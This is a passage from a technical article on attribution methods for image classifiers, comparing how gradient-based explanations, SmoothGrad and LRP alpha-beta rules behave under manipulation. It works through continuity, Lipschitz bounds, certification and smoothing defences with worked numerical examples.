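They attacked six methods, with 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each, on a network called VGG-16:

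- the gradient and gradient × input
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input
- guided backpropagation, which drops negative values during the backward pass
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before the backward pass
- LRP, with the α1β0 rule in all layers but the first

The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets for every method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. The attack on the gradient also worked on three other architectures, and the attack on LRP worked on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

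The attack succeeded against LRP, even though the same rule gave smooth curves for the moving digit. The two results are compatible because a continuous explanation can still have a large Lipschitz constant. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives an attacker 150,528 values to adjust, and many tiny changes can add up along a direction that a moving digit never takes. Smooth behaviour along one natural path is therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

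### Curvature and softplus

Dombrowski and her co-authors trace the gradient's problem to geometry. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. To keep the output unchanged, an attacker has to move the input along this surface, where the gradient changes direction only as the surface bends. For max(x1, x2), the inputs with output 1 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), where a vertical line meets a horizontal one. Curvature is how much the gradient's direction turns per unit of distance, and it is infinite at the corner because the gradient turns 90 degrees at a single point.

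Softplus rounds off such corners:

softplus(z) = (1/s)·log(1 + e^(s·z))

The parameter s sets the sharpness of softplus. Dombrowski et al. call it β, but it is unrelated to the alpha-beta rule. For large s, softplus is almost identical to ReLU. Its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−s·z)), rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps. Dombrowski et al. prove that the gradient of a softplus network, scaled to length 1, changes by at most s·C times the distance along the surface, where the constant C depends on the weights.

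This bound shows that a smaller s makes the gradient more robust, but the guarantee for any particular image is weak. In the proof, C contains products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, which can be very large in a deep network. The distance along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight-line distance between two images. The theorem doesn't cover LRP.

The remedy is to compute the explanation on a softplus copy of the network and keep the original for predictions. For the max network with s = 10, the slopes at (1.01, 1) are 0.525 for x1 and 0.475 for x2, so gradient × input gives (0.530, 0.475). At (1, 1.01) the scores swap. The ratio for this pair drops from 143 to 7.8 and stays there as the points get closer.

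In the experiments, lowering s restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images for all six methods, and a value around 1 worked well. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the softplus copy directly, but in 100 such attacks per method, the explanations were mostly further from the target than before. The drawback is that the explanation describes a slightly different function. With s = 1, a neuron whose weighted sum is zero passes 0.69 to the next layer instead of 0. Lowering s also made the gradient heatmaps look more like those of LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution.

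After the 2019 attack, researchers worked on making networks harder to manipulate and on proving that an explanation is stable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) reviews both lines of work. Several groups, including Dombrowski's in 2022, added regularization to make gradient-based explanations more robust. Others proved bounds on how much an explanation can change. In 2019, Levine and co-authors proved that a minimum share of the highest-scoring pixels would stay the same under a small perturbation. Later bounds covered the ranking of pixels, the distance between heatmaps and the local Lipschitz constant.

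### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and his co-authors had proposed a simpler way to smooth the gradient two years before the attack. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

average gradient = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(x + εi)

Each εi is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Smilkov and his co-authors recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of input values, and they saw little improvement in the heatmaps beyond 50 copies.

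With unlimited copies, the average gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at x is the average of f(x + ε). This holds because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Blurring rounds off the corners of f, much as softplus does. For a single ReLU neuron, Dombrowski and her co-authors prove that averaging over noise with a nearly Gaussian distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks the two methods differ, although their heatmaps look similar.

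The average also has a finite Lipschitz constant. The noisy copies of two inputs a distance r apart form two bell-shaped clouds, and the average gradients can differ only to the extent that the clouds don't overlap. The integral of the absolute difference between their densities is at most √(2/π)·r/σ. If the gradient is never longer than G, the average gradients therefore differ by at most G·√(2/π)·r/σ, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

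G·√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8·G/σ

With G = 1 and σ = 0.1, this constant is about 8. No smaller constant works in general, because the gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the averaged gradient rises there with a slope of exactly √(2/π)/σ. The bound G/(2σ) from *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* is therefore too small to hold for every function with gradients up to G.

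On max(x1, x2), the derivative for x1 is 1 for a noisy copy in which x1 is still larger and 0 otherwise. The averaged derivative is therefore the probability that x1 stays ahead:

Φ((x1 − x2)/(σ·√2))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the √2 appears because both inputs receive noise. With σ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.01, the result is 0.53. Multiplying the averaged gradient by the input gives (0.533, 0.472) at (1.01, 1) and (0.472, 0.533) at (1, 1.01).

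The continuity ratios for the points (1 + gap, 1) and (1, 1 + gap) are as follows:

| Gap | Gradient × input | Softplus, s = 10 | Averaged gradient × input, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 143 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,416 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

### What averaging costs

The most obvious drawback of averaging is the extra computation, since 50 copies need 50 forward and backward passes while a softplus copy of the network needs one. Even 50 copies are not always enough. On the max network, each copy contributes a derivative of either 0 or 1, so the average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.07. The true averaged derivatives for x1 at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) differ by only 0.056, so chance can easily reverse their order. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies.

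A finite average is also not continuous. If the user draws new noise for every explanation, two runs on the same input differ. Reusing the same 50 noise vectors makes the explanation repeatable, but the derivative still jumps by 0.02 whenever a noisy copy crosses the diagonal. SmoothGrad replaces a large jump with many small ones, and only the limit of infinitely many copies satisfies the Lipschitz bound. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) analyses how such averages converge for LRP.

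The other main drawback of averaging is blur. At (1.2, 1), x1 is clearly larger and a small change in x2 has no effect on f, but the averaged derivative for x2 is still 0.08 when σ is 0.1. At (1.5, 1) it is only 0.0002, so the blur in this example is confined to a strip a few σ wide along the diagonal. A deep network has borders between linear regions everywhere, and noisy copies of an image lie far from the original. With σ = 0.15 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the distance is typically about 58 for a 224 × 224 colour image. An average over such copies describes how the network responds to grainy versions of the picture and contains little information about the linear region that produced the actual prediction.

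Some of these noisy copies are not valid images, because adding noise to a black pixel makes its brightness negative half of the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of noise that averaging itself introduces, and reports that their share can reach 12.62%.

Averaging can also break conservation. At (1.2, 1), multiplying the averaged gradient by the original input gives scores that sum to 1.18, while f is 1.2. An alternative is to average the gradient × input scores of the noisy copies. In a network without biases, the averaged scores sum to the average output over the copies, which at (1, 1) is 1.06, while f is 1.

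Whether the blur is worth it depends on what the gradient noise means. Smilkov and his co-authors suspect the noise is essentially meaningless local variation, but they admit that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. They evaluated SmoothGrad by eye, and in a random sample of 200 images they found its heatmaps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But a coherent heatmap can still describe the network poorly, and SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity in the tests by Kiourti and her co-authors.

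### Averaging LRP

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides methods for reducing gradient noise into those that add noise and those that change backpropagation. LRP is in the second group, but users can combine it with added noise. Montavon and his co-authors recommend a related trick for untidy LRP heatmaps. They shift the image by a few pixels in various directions, compute a heatmap for each shifted copy, shift the heatmaps back and average them.

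In *SmoothLRP* (2021), Raulf, Däubener and colleagues replaced the shifts with Gaussian noise. They averaged the LRP scores of 50 noisy copies with σ = 0.05 and tried this with several LRP rules on VGG-16. They described the improvements on their main example, a photograph of a castle, as minor. One improvement, a larger and more connected area of positive relevance around the castle, was clearest for LRP-0, the rule with the noisiest scores. LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to each signed contribution, and in ReLU networks without biases it gives the same scores as gradient × input.

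They then applied averaging to a composite of LRP rules, with different rules in different layers, on 300 ImageNet photographs. Background noise decreased in almost every heatmap, but details and edges often faded as well. When six people chose the better explanation for a selection of images, they tended to prefer plain LRP where its heatmap showed many details and edges. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but their preference is what we would expect from blurring.

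The spread of scores across noisy copies can also be informative, and averaging hides it. Raulf and his co-authors found that LRP scores varied more for adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong prediction. A threshold on this variance detected 138 of 253 such images. Painting the most variable pixels white, 1,000 at a time, restored the correct label for 44 of the 138. They don't report how many ordinary images the threshold would flag, so its value as a detector is unclear.

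### Certified pixels

An average over noise makes it possible to prove that parts of a heatmap are stable. Anani and her co-authors do this for individual pixels, and their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Add noise with σ = 0.15 to the image 100 times and compute a heatmap for each copy.
2. In each heatmap, mark the K% of pixels with the highest scores as important and the rest as unimportant.
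3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark with a probability above 0.75. Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee covers every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 · 0.674 ≈ 0.10

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for making classifiers provably robust. Moving the image by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹ of the probability by at most r/σ. A probability that starts above 0.75 therefore stays above 0.5 within this radius, so the pixel keeps its majority mark. A new run on the altered image might abstain, but it should not certify the opposite mark. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the procedure estimates the probability from samples.

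A radius of 0.10 is small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) translates a radius of 1.0 into a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels or 8 levels in each of 1,000. A radius of 0.10 therefore allows a change of about 25 levels in one pixel or less than one level in each of 1,000. The guarantee covers only the majority mark under noise, so the original heatmap can still jump and the sizes of the scores can change. A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more samples. At a threshold of 0.95, no method had any certified pixels, because if a pixel's true probability were exactly 0.95, all 100 copies would agree 0.6% of the time, which is too often for 99.9% confidence.

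Anani and her co-authors certified 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers, though they left LRP out for the one transformer. For input-pixel heatmaps, RISE had the most certified pixels, LRP came second, and the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients had almost none. RISE covers the image with random masks and records how the output changes. With 6,000 masks, certifying one image takes 600,000 forward passes, while LRP takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

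Like other continuity measures, certification can give an uninformative heatmap a high score. When the researchers computed the heatmaps at the last convolutional layer instead, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels on most of the networks, but their heatmaps were nearly constant grids that located objects no better than chance. For this reason, the tests also included grids of four photographs, in which a good explanation should mark only the one that shows the class in question. LRP and RISE did well on this test at the input layer, and deleting their certified pixels caused the steepest initial drop in the network's confidence.

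Anani and her co-authors say the gradient-based methods failed at the input layer because they depend on the size of the input values. This can't be the whole reason, because the plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input and failed too. Frequent switches between linear regions would affect all of these methods. The LRP heatmaps, which came mostly from the α1β0 rule, kept many more of their pixels under the same noise and test, so averaging alone doesn't explain their stability.

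## The alpha-beta rule: separate shares for positive and negative contributions

Gradient × input jumps because a neuron still passes large positive and negative scores to its inputs when its excitation P and inhibition N nearly cancel, and all of these scores disappear when the neuron switches off. The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and his co-authors proposed together with LRP, avoids this by limiting the scores a neuron passes on to a fixed multiple of the relevance it receives.

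### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

Suppose neuron k has relevance Rk, and input j contributes aj·wjk to its sum. The part of Rk that goes to input j is

R(j←k) = (α·(aj·wjk)⁺ / Pk − β·(aj·wjk)⁻ / Nk)·Rk

Here (·)⁺ keeps a positive contribution and sets a negative one to zero, while (·)⁻ takes the absolute value of a negative contribution and sets a positive one to zero. So at most one of the two terms is nonzero for each input.

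Take the neuron from the background section with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1.5, 2 and −1. Its output is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. LRP-α2β1 divides this relevance as follows:

1. Split the contributions 3, 2 and −3 into an exciting group with P = 3 + 2 = 5 and an inhibiting group with N = 3.
2. Divide each contribution by the total of its own group. The exciting inputs have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the only inhibiting input has a share of 1.
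3. Distribute α·R = 4 over the exciting inputs, which gives 2.4 and 1.6.
4. Distribute −β·R = −2 over the inhibiting inputs, which gives −2.

The three parts sum to 2. LRP-α1β0 distributes only the original 2 over the exciting inputs, and LRP-0 divides each contribution by P − N without separating the groups:

| Contribution | LRP-α1β0 | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
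| −3 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

When the third input rises from 3 to 4.9, the neuron's output falls to 0.1, and the neuron is about to switch off. If its relevance also falls to 0.1, LRP-0 gives 3, 2 and −4.9, so the scores have not shrunk. LRP-α2β1 gives 0.12, 0.08 and −0.1, so its scores change very little when the neuron switches off.

LRP-0 is an alpha-beta rule whose α differs from neuron to neuron, with α = P/(P − N) and β = N/(P − N). When P = 5 and N = 4.9, α is 50. Fixing α for all neurons prevents it from growing this large when P and N are close.

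### Why alpha minus beta equals 1, and where this fails

The exciting inputs receive α·R in total and the inhibiting inputs receive −β·R, so together they receive (α − β)·R. Setting α − β = 1 makes this equal to R, so relevance is conserved. This leaves one free parameter, β, which must be at least zero, so *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* calls the rule LRP-β and writes α as 1 + β.

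The argument assumes that the neuron has both exciting and inhibiting inputs. If it has no inhibiting inputs, the second term is zero divided by zero. Montavon and colleagues suggest adding small stabilizing terms to avoid such divisions, which makes the second term zero. But then no input receives −β·R, so the neuron passes on α·R instead of R.

The error can be large. On the max network at (2, 1), the output neuron and the neuron max(0, x1 + x2) both lack inhibiting inputs. LRP-α2β1 doubles the relevance at each of them, so the final scores are 6 and 1, which sum to 7 instead of the output of 2. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 for any neuron without inhibiting inputs, regardless of the setting for other neurons, corrects this. The scores at (2, 1) are then 2 and 0, which sum to 2. All later figures for LRP-α2β1 follow this convention.

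### Choosing between the two versions

The rule's developers changed their advice on α and β. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that α = 2 and β = 1 gave sharp, nice-looking heatmaps for a wide range of networks, and that the negative scores could show evidence against the predicted class. A year later, Montavon and colleagues made LRP-α1β0 the default for hidden layers. They suggested switching to LRP-α2β1 if the heatmaps are too diffuse or the user needs negative scores.

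LRP-α2β1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Depth plausibly matters because LRP-α2β1 redistributes a relevance of R as 2·R in positive scores and R in negative ones. The total absolute score can therefore triple at each layer, whereas LRP-α1β0 leaves it unchanged.

The drawback of LRP-α1β0 is that it never produces a negative score when the output is positive. In the example neuron, the third input cancelled 3 of the 5 units of excitation, yet it gets a score of 0, the same as an input that had no effect. Such a heatmap can't show a user which evidence counted against a diagnosis.

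Montavon and his co-authors also recommend designing the network with few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons there. They prefer average pooling to max-pooling and recommend forcing the biases to be zero or negative during training. The pooling and bias recommendations are conditions for continuity.

If neither version gives satisfactory heatmaps, they suggest trying other rules and choosing among them by pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring features first and records how quickly the output falls. This procedure discourages large values of β, though it doesn't reward continuity. In a similar test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* found that results got worse when β was too high.

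A full LRP-α1β0 explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient. For each layer, the software makes a copy that keeps only the positive weights and has no biases. It runs the layer's inputs forward through the copy to get P for every neuron, then divides each neuron's relevance by its P. Finally, it sends the quotients backward through the copy and multiplies the result by the inputs.

The rule also has a version for transformers. *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes gradients and all alpha-beta rules as outcomes of a two-player game on the network's graph. The full paper, *Playing the network backward* (2026), derives an alpha-beta rule for attention blocks, where each output is a weighted average over input positions. The rule multiplies each contribution by its attention weight, then sorts them by sign, as in an ordinary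 layer.

### The max network again

When x1 is larger than x2, f equals x1, and LRP-α1β0 distributes this value in two steps. The output neuron receives 0.5·(x1 − x2) from one hidden neuron and 0.5·(x1 + x2) from another. Both contributions are positive, so each of these neurons gets a relevance equal to its contribution.

The neuron max(0, x1 − x2) has only one exciting input, x1, which gets the whole 0.5·(x1 − x2). The neuron max(0, x1 + x2) divides its relevance in proportion to its inputs, so x1 gets 0.5·x1 and x2 gets 0.5·x2. The totals are

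R(x) = (x1 − 0.5·x2, 0.5·x2)

The two variables swap roles on the other side of the diagonal. On the diagonal itself, both formulas give each variable half of the output, so the scores are continuous there.

The scores change by 0.02 in total between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are 0.0141 apart. This gives a ratio of about 1.41, compared with 143 for gradient × input, and the ratio stays the same as the points approach each other. No pair of points gives a higher ratio, because the scores are linear on each side of the diagonal and change fastest when one variable rises and the other falls by the same amount. Montavon and colleagues' continuity measure is therefore √2 for this explanation, not far above 1, the minimum for any conserving method.

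### Why LRP-α1β0 is continuous

Montavon and colleagues state that the explanation is continuous and illustrate this with the max network. A general proof needs only three assumptions: LRP-α1β0 in every layer, biases that are zero or negative, and an output that is never negative.

As long as a neuron's excitation P is positive, the rule multiplies continuous quantities and divides them by a continuous quantity that isn't zero, so the result is continuous, even where the neuron switches on or off. Continuity can fail only at P = 0, where the proportions between the exciting inputs are undefined. Close to that point, a tiny change can move all of a neuron's relevance from one input to another.

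This does no harm if the relevance vanishes first. With a bias b of at most zero, the neuron's activation is

a = max(0, P − N + b) ≤ P

so the activation goes to zero along with P. It remains to show that the relevance goes to zero too, which follows if Rk is never more than some constant C times ak. For the output neuron this holds with C = 1, because its relevance is its activation. In the layer below, an input j receives

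Rj = aj·Σk wjk⁺·Rk/Pk ≤ aj·C·Σk wjk⁺

since Rk/Pk is at most C·ak/Pk, which is at most C. Its relevance is thus also limited to a constant times its activation, and the argument repeats down to the input features. However wildly the proportions change near P = 0, they are proportions of almost nothing.

The alpha-beta rule has a finite Lipschitz constant. Each part has the form (u/P)·R, where u is one positive contribution. Because u is at most P and R is at most C·P, the slope of each part is at most C times the sum of the slopes of u and P, plus the slope of R, all of which are finite. But this bound grows with the weights and accumulates over the layers, so it can be very large for a deep network. This is consistent with the successful attack on LRP by Dombrowski and her colleagues.

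The assumption about the output matters because a classifier's raw score for a class can be −5 while the last neuron's excitation is close to zero. LRP-α1β0 then divides a relevance of −5 in almost arbitrary proportions. Applying an extra max(0, ·) to the network's output, as Montavon and his co-authors do, prevents this.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP-α1β0 also follows from Taylor expansion, which is why it is called "deep Taylor LRP" in the moving-digit experiment. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point using its slopes there. If the function is zero at the reference point (a root), the terms of the expansion account for the whole output, and each term can serve as one feature's score. Finding a suitable root for an entire network is slow, so Montavon, Bach and colleagues expand each neuron separately in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with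 Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015).

Suppose a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant c:

R = c·max(0, P − N + b)

We find a root by shrinking all the exciting inputs by the same factor, leaving the inhibiting inputs unchanged, until the neuron reaches zero. In the example neuron, with contributions of 3, 2 and −3 and no bias, this happens when the exciting contributions have shrunk to 60%, or 1.8 and 1.2. The decreases, 1.2 and 0.8, are the scores that LRP-α1β0 gives these inputs. The inhibiting input gets 0 because it didn't change.

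The calculation is the same for any neuron without a bias. Exciting contributions are multiplied by N/P, so an input that contributed u loses u·(1 − N/P) = u·(P − N)/P. Multiplying this loss by c gives (u/P)·R, which is the rule for α = 1 and β = 0. A negative bias changes the factor but not the result.

If a positive bias b is larger than N, the neuron is still on after all the exciting inputs have shrunk to zero, so the search finds no root. A root always exists when the bias is at most zero. The continuity proof needed the same condition.

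The derivation also assumes that c is constant. This is exactly true for the hidden neurons in the max network, which all have c = 0.5. In a deeper network, c depends on the activations, and Montavon and colleagues argue only that the dependence is weak, because two nested sums dilute it. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore gives good reason to use the rule in deep networks but does not prove it correct. The 2015 paper also describes a stricter alternative, which trains a small model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below and then expands that model. Its scores are conserved only as accurately as the model predicts, and training such models for a large network is a lot of work.

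Input features that can be negative need other rules, because the search for a root must stay within the permitted values. For pixels with values between l ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0, the search moves pixels with positive weights towards l and pixels with negative weights towards h. For features without limits, it takes the nearest root in any direction, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In the example neuron, this rule would give scores of 0.62, 1.10 and 0.28, so the input that lowered the sum gets a positive score.

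Montavon, Bach and colleagues tested both input rules, the squared-we
rule and the pixel rule, on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons and biases held at or below zero. Each image showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and the network learned to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 otherwise. When they expanded the whole network at a nearby point where the output was almost zero, the sum of the scores differed from the output by 24.5 on average, compared with 0.0 for deep Taylor decomposition. Both rules produced blurred heatmaps, but those from the pixel rule aligned well with the digits, while those from the squared-weight rule were slightly misaligned.

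### Positive biases and max-pooling

Networks that people download and explain were usually not trained with restricted biases. A single neuron shows what can happen:

f(x) = max(0, x1 + x2 + 1)

At (0.01, 0) the output is 1.01, and x1 is the only exciting input, so LRP-α1β0 gives it the whole 1.01. At (0, 0.01) all of it goes to x2. The ratio of the changes is 143, the same as for gradient × input at the diagonal of the max network, and it grows without limit as the points approach the origin. Gradient × input gives the exciting input a score of 0.01 and the other input 0, so its ratio is only 1.41, whereas on the max network it had the larger ratio of the two methods.

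Treating the bias as another exciting input with its own share of the relevance restores continuity. At (0.01, 0), x1 then gets 0.01 and the bias gets 1. But the feature scores no longer sum to the output, so much LRP software ignores biases in the backward pass, which leaves the risk of discontinuity. This risk is probably small in wide layers, where hundreds of active inputs keep P well away from zero. It is greatest for neurons that are active mainly because of their bias.

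Max-pooling causes a more ordinary failure. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest value from a group of neurons, usually neighbours in the image. Bach and his co-authors gave all of the relevance to the neuron with that value. For a pool with the values 1.01 and 1, this gives scores of (1.01, 0), and when the values swap, the scores become (0, 1.01). Gradient × input gives the same scores for max(x1, x2), with the same jump. Using the alpha-beta rule in the other layers can't remove the jump.

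Montavon, Bach and colleagues instead divide relevance in proportion to the activations:

Rj = aj / (a1 + a2 + …)·R

For the same pool, the scores are now 0.5075 and 0.5025, and swapping the values swaps the scores. The ratio for this pair is 0.7, and the largest ratio for any pair is about 2.2, near the points where one of the values is zero. The continuity proof still applies, because the largest of several non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. The drawback is that every neuron in the pool receives credit for its own activation, even though only the largest activation reached the next layer.

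### What happens when beta is above zero

Some LRP rules produce discontinuous explanations, so *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is too general when it says that LRP avoids discontinuities because it doesn't rely on gradients. In a network without biases, LRP-0 jumps wherever gradient × input does, and the alpha-beta rule has a different discontinuity when β is above zero.

For x1 > x2 > 0 on the max network, LRP-α2β1 gives

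R(x) = (1.5·x1 − x2, x2 − 0.5·x1)

It behaves well at the diagonal, where the pair (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) has a ratio of 2.8. The trouble is at the edge, where x2 reaches zero:

| Point | LRP-α1β0 | LRP-α2β1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.05) | (1.4, −0.4) |
| (1, 0.01) | (0.995, 0.005) | (1.49, −0.49) |
| (1, 0.001) | (0.9995, 0.0005) | (1.499, −0.499) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With x1 fixed at 1, the LRP-α2β1 scores approach (1.5, −0.5) as x2 shrinks toward 0, but at the input (1, 0) the scores are (1, 0). The neuron max(0, x1 − x2) causes this jump. While x2 is positive, it is the neuron's only inhibiting input, so it gets the full −β·R no matter how little it inhibits. At x2 = 0 the neuron has no inhibition, and the convention sets α to 1. Between the inputs (1, 0.001) and (1, 0), the ratio of the change in scores to the change in input is 998.

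Only the negative contributions, N, cause a problem here. When they vanish, the neuron becomes more active, so the share −β·R can be large just where its division among the inputs becomes undefined. The positive contributions, P, don't cause this problem because the neuron switches off when they vanish, leaving no relevance to distribute.

A different convention doesn't help in general. If the rule keeps α = 2 at (1, 0) and drops the missing term, the score of x2 still jumps and conservation also fails. Assigning the scores (1.5, −0.5) at (1, 0) would close the gap in this example, but the same approach fails for a neuron such as max(0, x1 − x2 − x3). Near (1, 0, 0), either x2 or x3 can be the only inhibiting input and receive all of −β·R, so no scores assigned at (1, 0, 0) can match both cases.

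In deeper networks, the jumps can also reappear at the borders between linear regions. Suppose a hidden neuron is the only inhibiting input of a neuron above it. When the hidden neuron switches on, its activation is almost zero, but it immediately receives −β times the upper neuron's relevance and passes this on to its own inputs. With many active inhibiting inputs, a neuron that has just switched on would get only a tiny share, so large jumps of this kind should be rare in wide layers. LRP-α2β1 may therefore look smooth in most practical comparisons even though its Lipschitz constant is infinite.

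### How large the scores can get

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which appeared in 2025 and then as a Findings paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, shows how β affects the size of the scores. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of f(x). For a network with n layers, they prove that the range of any one score, from its lowest possible value to its highest, is at most

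- 1 if β = 0
- 2^(n−1)·(1 + 2β)·(1 + β)^(n−1) if β is above zero

Neither bound contains the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. They differ because the alpha-beta rule divides every contribution by the total of its group, so doubling all the weights of a neuron leaves the shares unchanged. The bounds are independent of the weights only because the maps start from 1. If the maps start from f(x), the bounds have to be multiplied by the largest possible output, which depends on the weights.

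The proof follows the positive and negative relevance separately from layer to layer. If a layer has p units of positive relevance and q units of negative relevance, then the layer below has at most (1 + β)·p + β·q positive units and β·p + (1 + β)·q negative ones. Binder and his co-authors simplify these expressions generously. Adding them up directly shows that the total grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2β per layer, which gives a tighter bound of (1 + 2β)^n:

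| Layers | β = 0 | β = 1, published bound | β = 1, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 48 | 27 |
| 16 | 1 | 3,221,225,472 | 43,046,721 |

Both bounds assume a worst case in which positive and negative relevance never cancel. In practice, the two kinds of relevance often meet at the same neuron and partly cancel. On the two-layer max network, the published bound for β = 1 is 12, but a score divided by the output always lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

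The bounds matter for methods that average explanations over altered copies of an input, such as SmoothLRP. The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies for every method, but the starting size of the error depends on the range V of the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, the error of one score is at most t with probability 1 − δ if the number of copies is at least

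m = V²·ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, LRP-α1β0 needs 185 copies regardless of network depth. For LRP-α2β1, the published bound is about 425,000 copies with three layers and about 2·10²¹ with 16 layers, which is too large to be useful.

Even the guarantee for 185 copies has limited use for individual scores. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 scores that sum to 1, so an error of 0.1 is about 15,000 times the average score. The guarantee is more useful for the total over a region, such as the share of relevance in the left half of an X-ray. With β = 0 this share also lies between 0 and 1, so 185 copies are enough here too.

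Binder and his co-authors tested the speed of convergence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three trained networks. For each photograph, they computed two averages from separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and measured the distance between the two averages. On EfficientNet-V2-S, with 50 noisy copies in each set, the median distance for gradient × input was 1,461 times that for LRP-α1β0 and 447 times that for LRP-α2β1.

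Most of this gap is a difference in scale. After they rescaled every averaged map to length 1, the ratios fell to 7.7 and 3.0. On ResNet-50, LRP-α2β1 had no advantage over the squared gradient at 25 copies, although LRP-α1β0 still had about half the squared gradient's distance. The rescaled comparison is fairer, and it favours β = 0 much more clearly than β = 1.

Independence from the weights is also a drawback, because an explanation that depends little on the weights may reveal little about the particular model. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that LRP fails sanity checks that test for this dependence.

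Bounding the scores also doesn't limit how fast they change. For the neuron max(0, x1 + x2 + 1), the LRP-α1β0 scores divided by the output are (1, 0) at one point and (0, 1) at a neighbouring one. Both scores stay between 0 and 1, but each changes by 1 between these points.

Averaging over Gaussian noise turns a bound on the scores into a bound on their change. If the absolute scores in every map sum to at most S, the same calculation as for SmoothGrad gives the averaged maps a Lipschitz constant of at most

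S·√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8·S/σ

For maps that start from 1, LRP-α1β0 has S = 1. With σ = 0.1 and unlimited copies, the constant is at most 8 for any weights and depth, with or without positive biases. For LRP-α2β1 in a 16-layer network, the best available value of S is 43 million.

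## How the rules trade continuity against agreement with the gradient

At (2, 1) on the max network, gradient × input gives the scores (2, 0) and LRP-α1β0 gives (1.5, 0.5). Gradient × input matches the gradient, but its scores jump where x1 = x2. LRP-α1β0 is continuous, but it gives x2 a quarter of the output at a point where small changes in x2 have no effect. We can measure how far an explanation is from the gradient by adding up the absolute differences between its scores and those of gradient × input, which gives 1 for LRP-α1β0 here. Other LRP rules fall between these two methods.

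### LRP-0 equals gradient × input

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions of its inputs. If zk is the sum of the contributions to neuron k, input j receives

R(j←k) = (aj·wjk / zk)·Rk

In a ReLU network without biases, the result is exactly gradient × input. To prove it, start at the top and suppose that every neuron k in some layer has relevance Rk = ak·gk, where gk is the derivative of f with respect to ak. This holds for the output neuron, whose relevance is f and whose derivative is 1. If neuron k is on, its activation ak equals zk, so the two cancel and input j receives aj·wjk·gk. If neuron k is off, it has no relevance to pass on. Input j therefore collects

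Rj = aj·Σ wjk·gk

where the sum runs over the neurons that are on. By the chain rule, this sum is the derivative of f with respect to aj, so Rj has the same form as Rk. Repeating the step down to the input features gives xi·∂f/∂xi.

At (2, 1), for example, the neuron max(0, x1 − x2) has relevance 0.5 and passes 1 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. The neuron max(0, x1 + x2) has relevance 1.5 and passes 1 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. The totals are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

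Ancona and colleagues credit this result to two groups who published it in 2016, and they prove a version for other activation functions. LRP-0 always equals gradient × input with each neuron's slope replaced by its output divided by its weighted sum, z. For a ReLU, this ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07.

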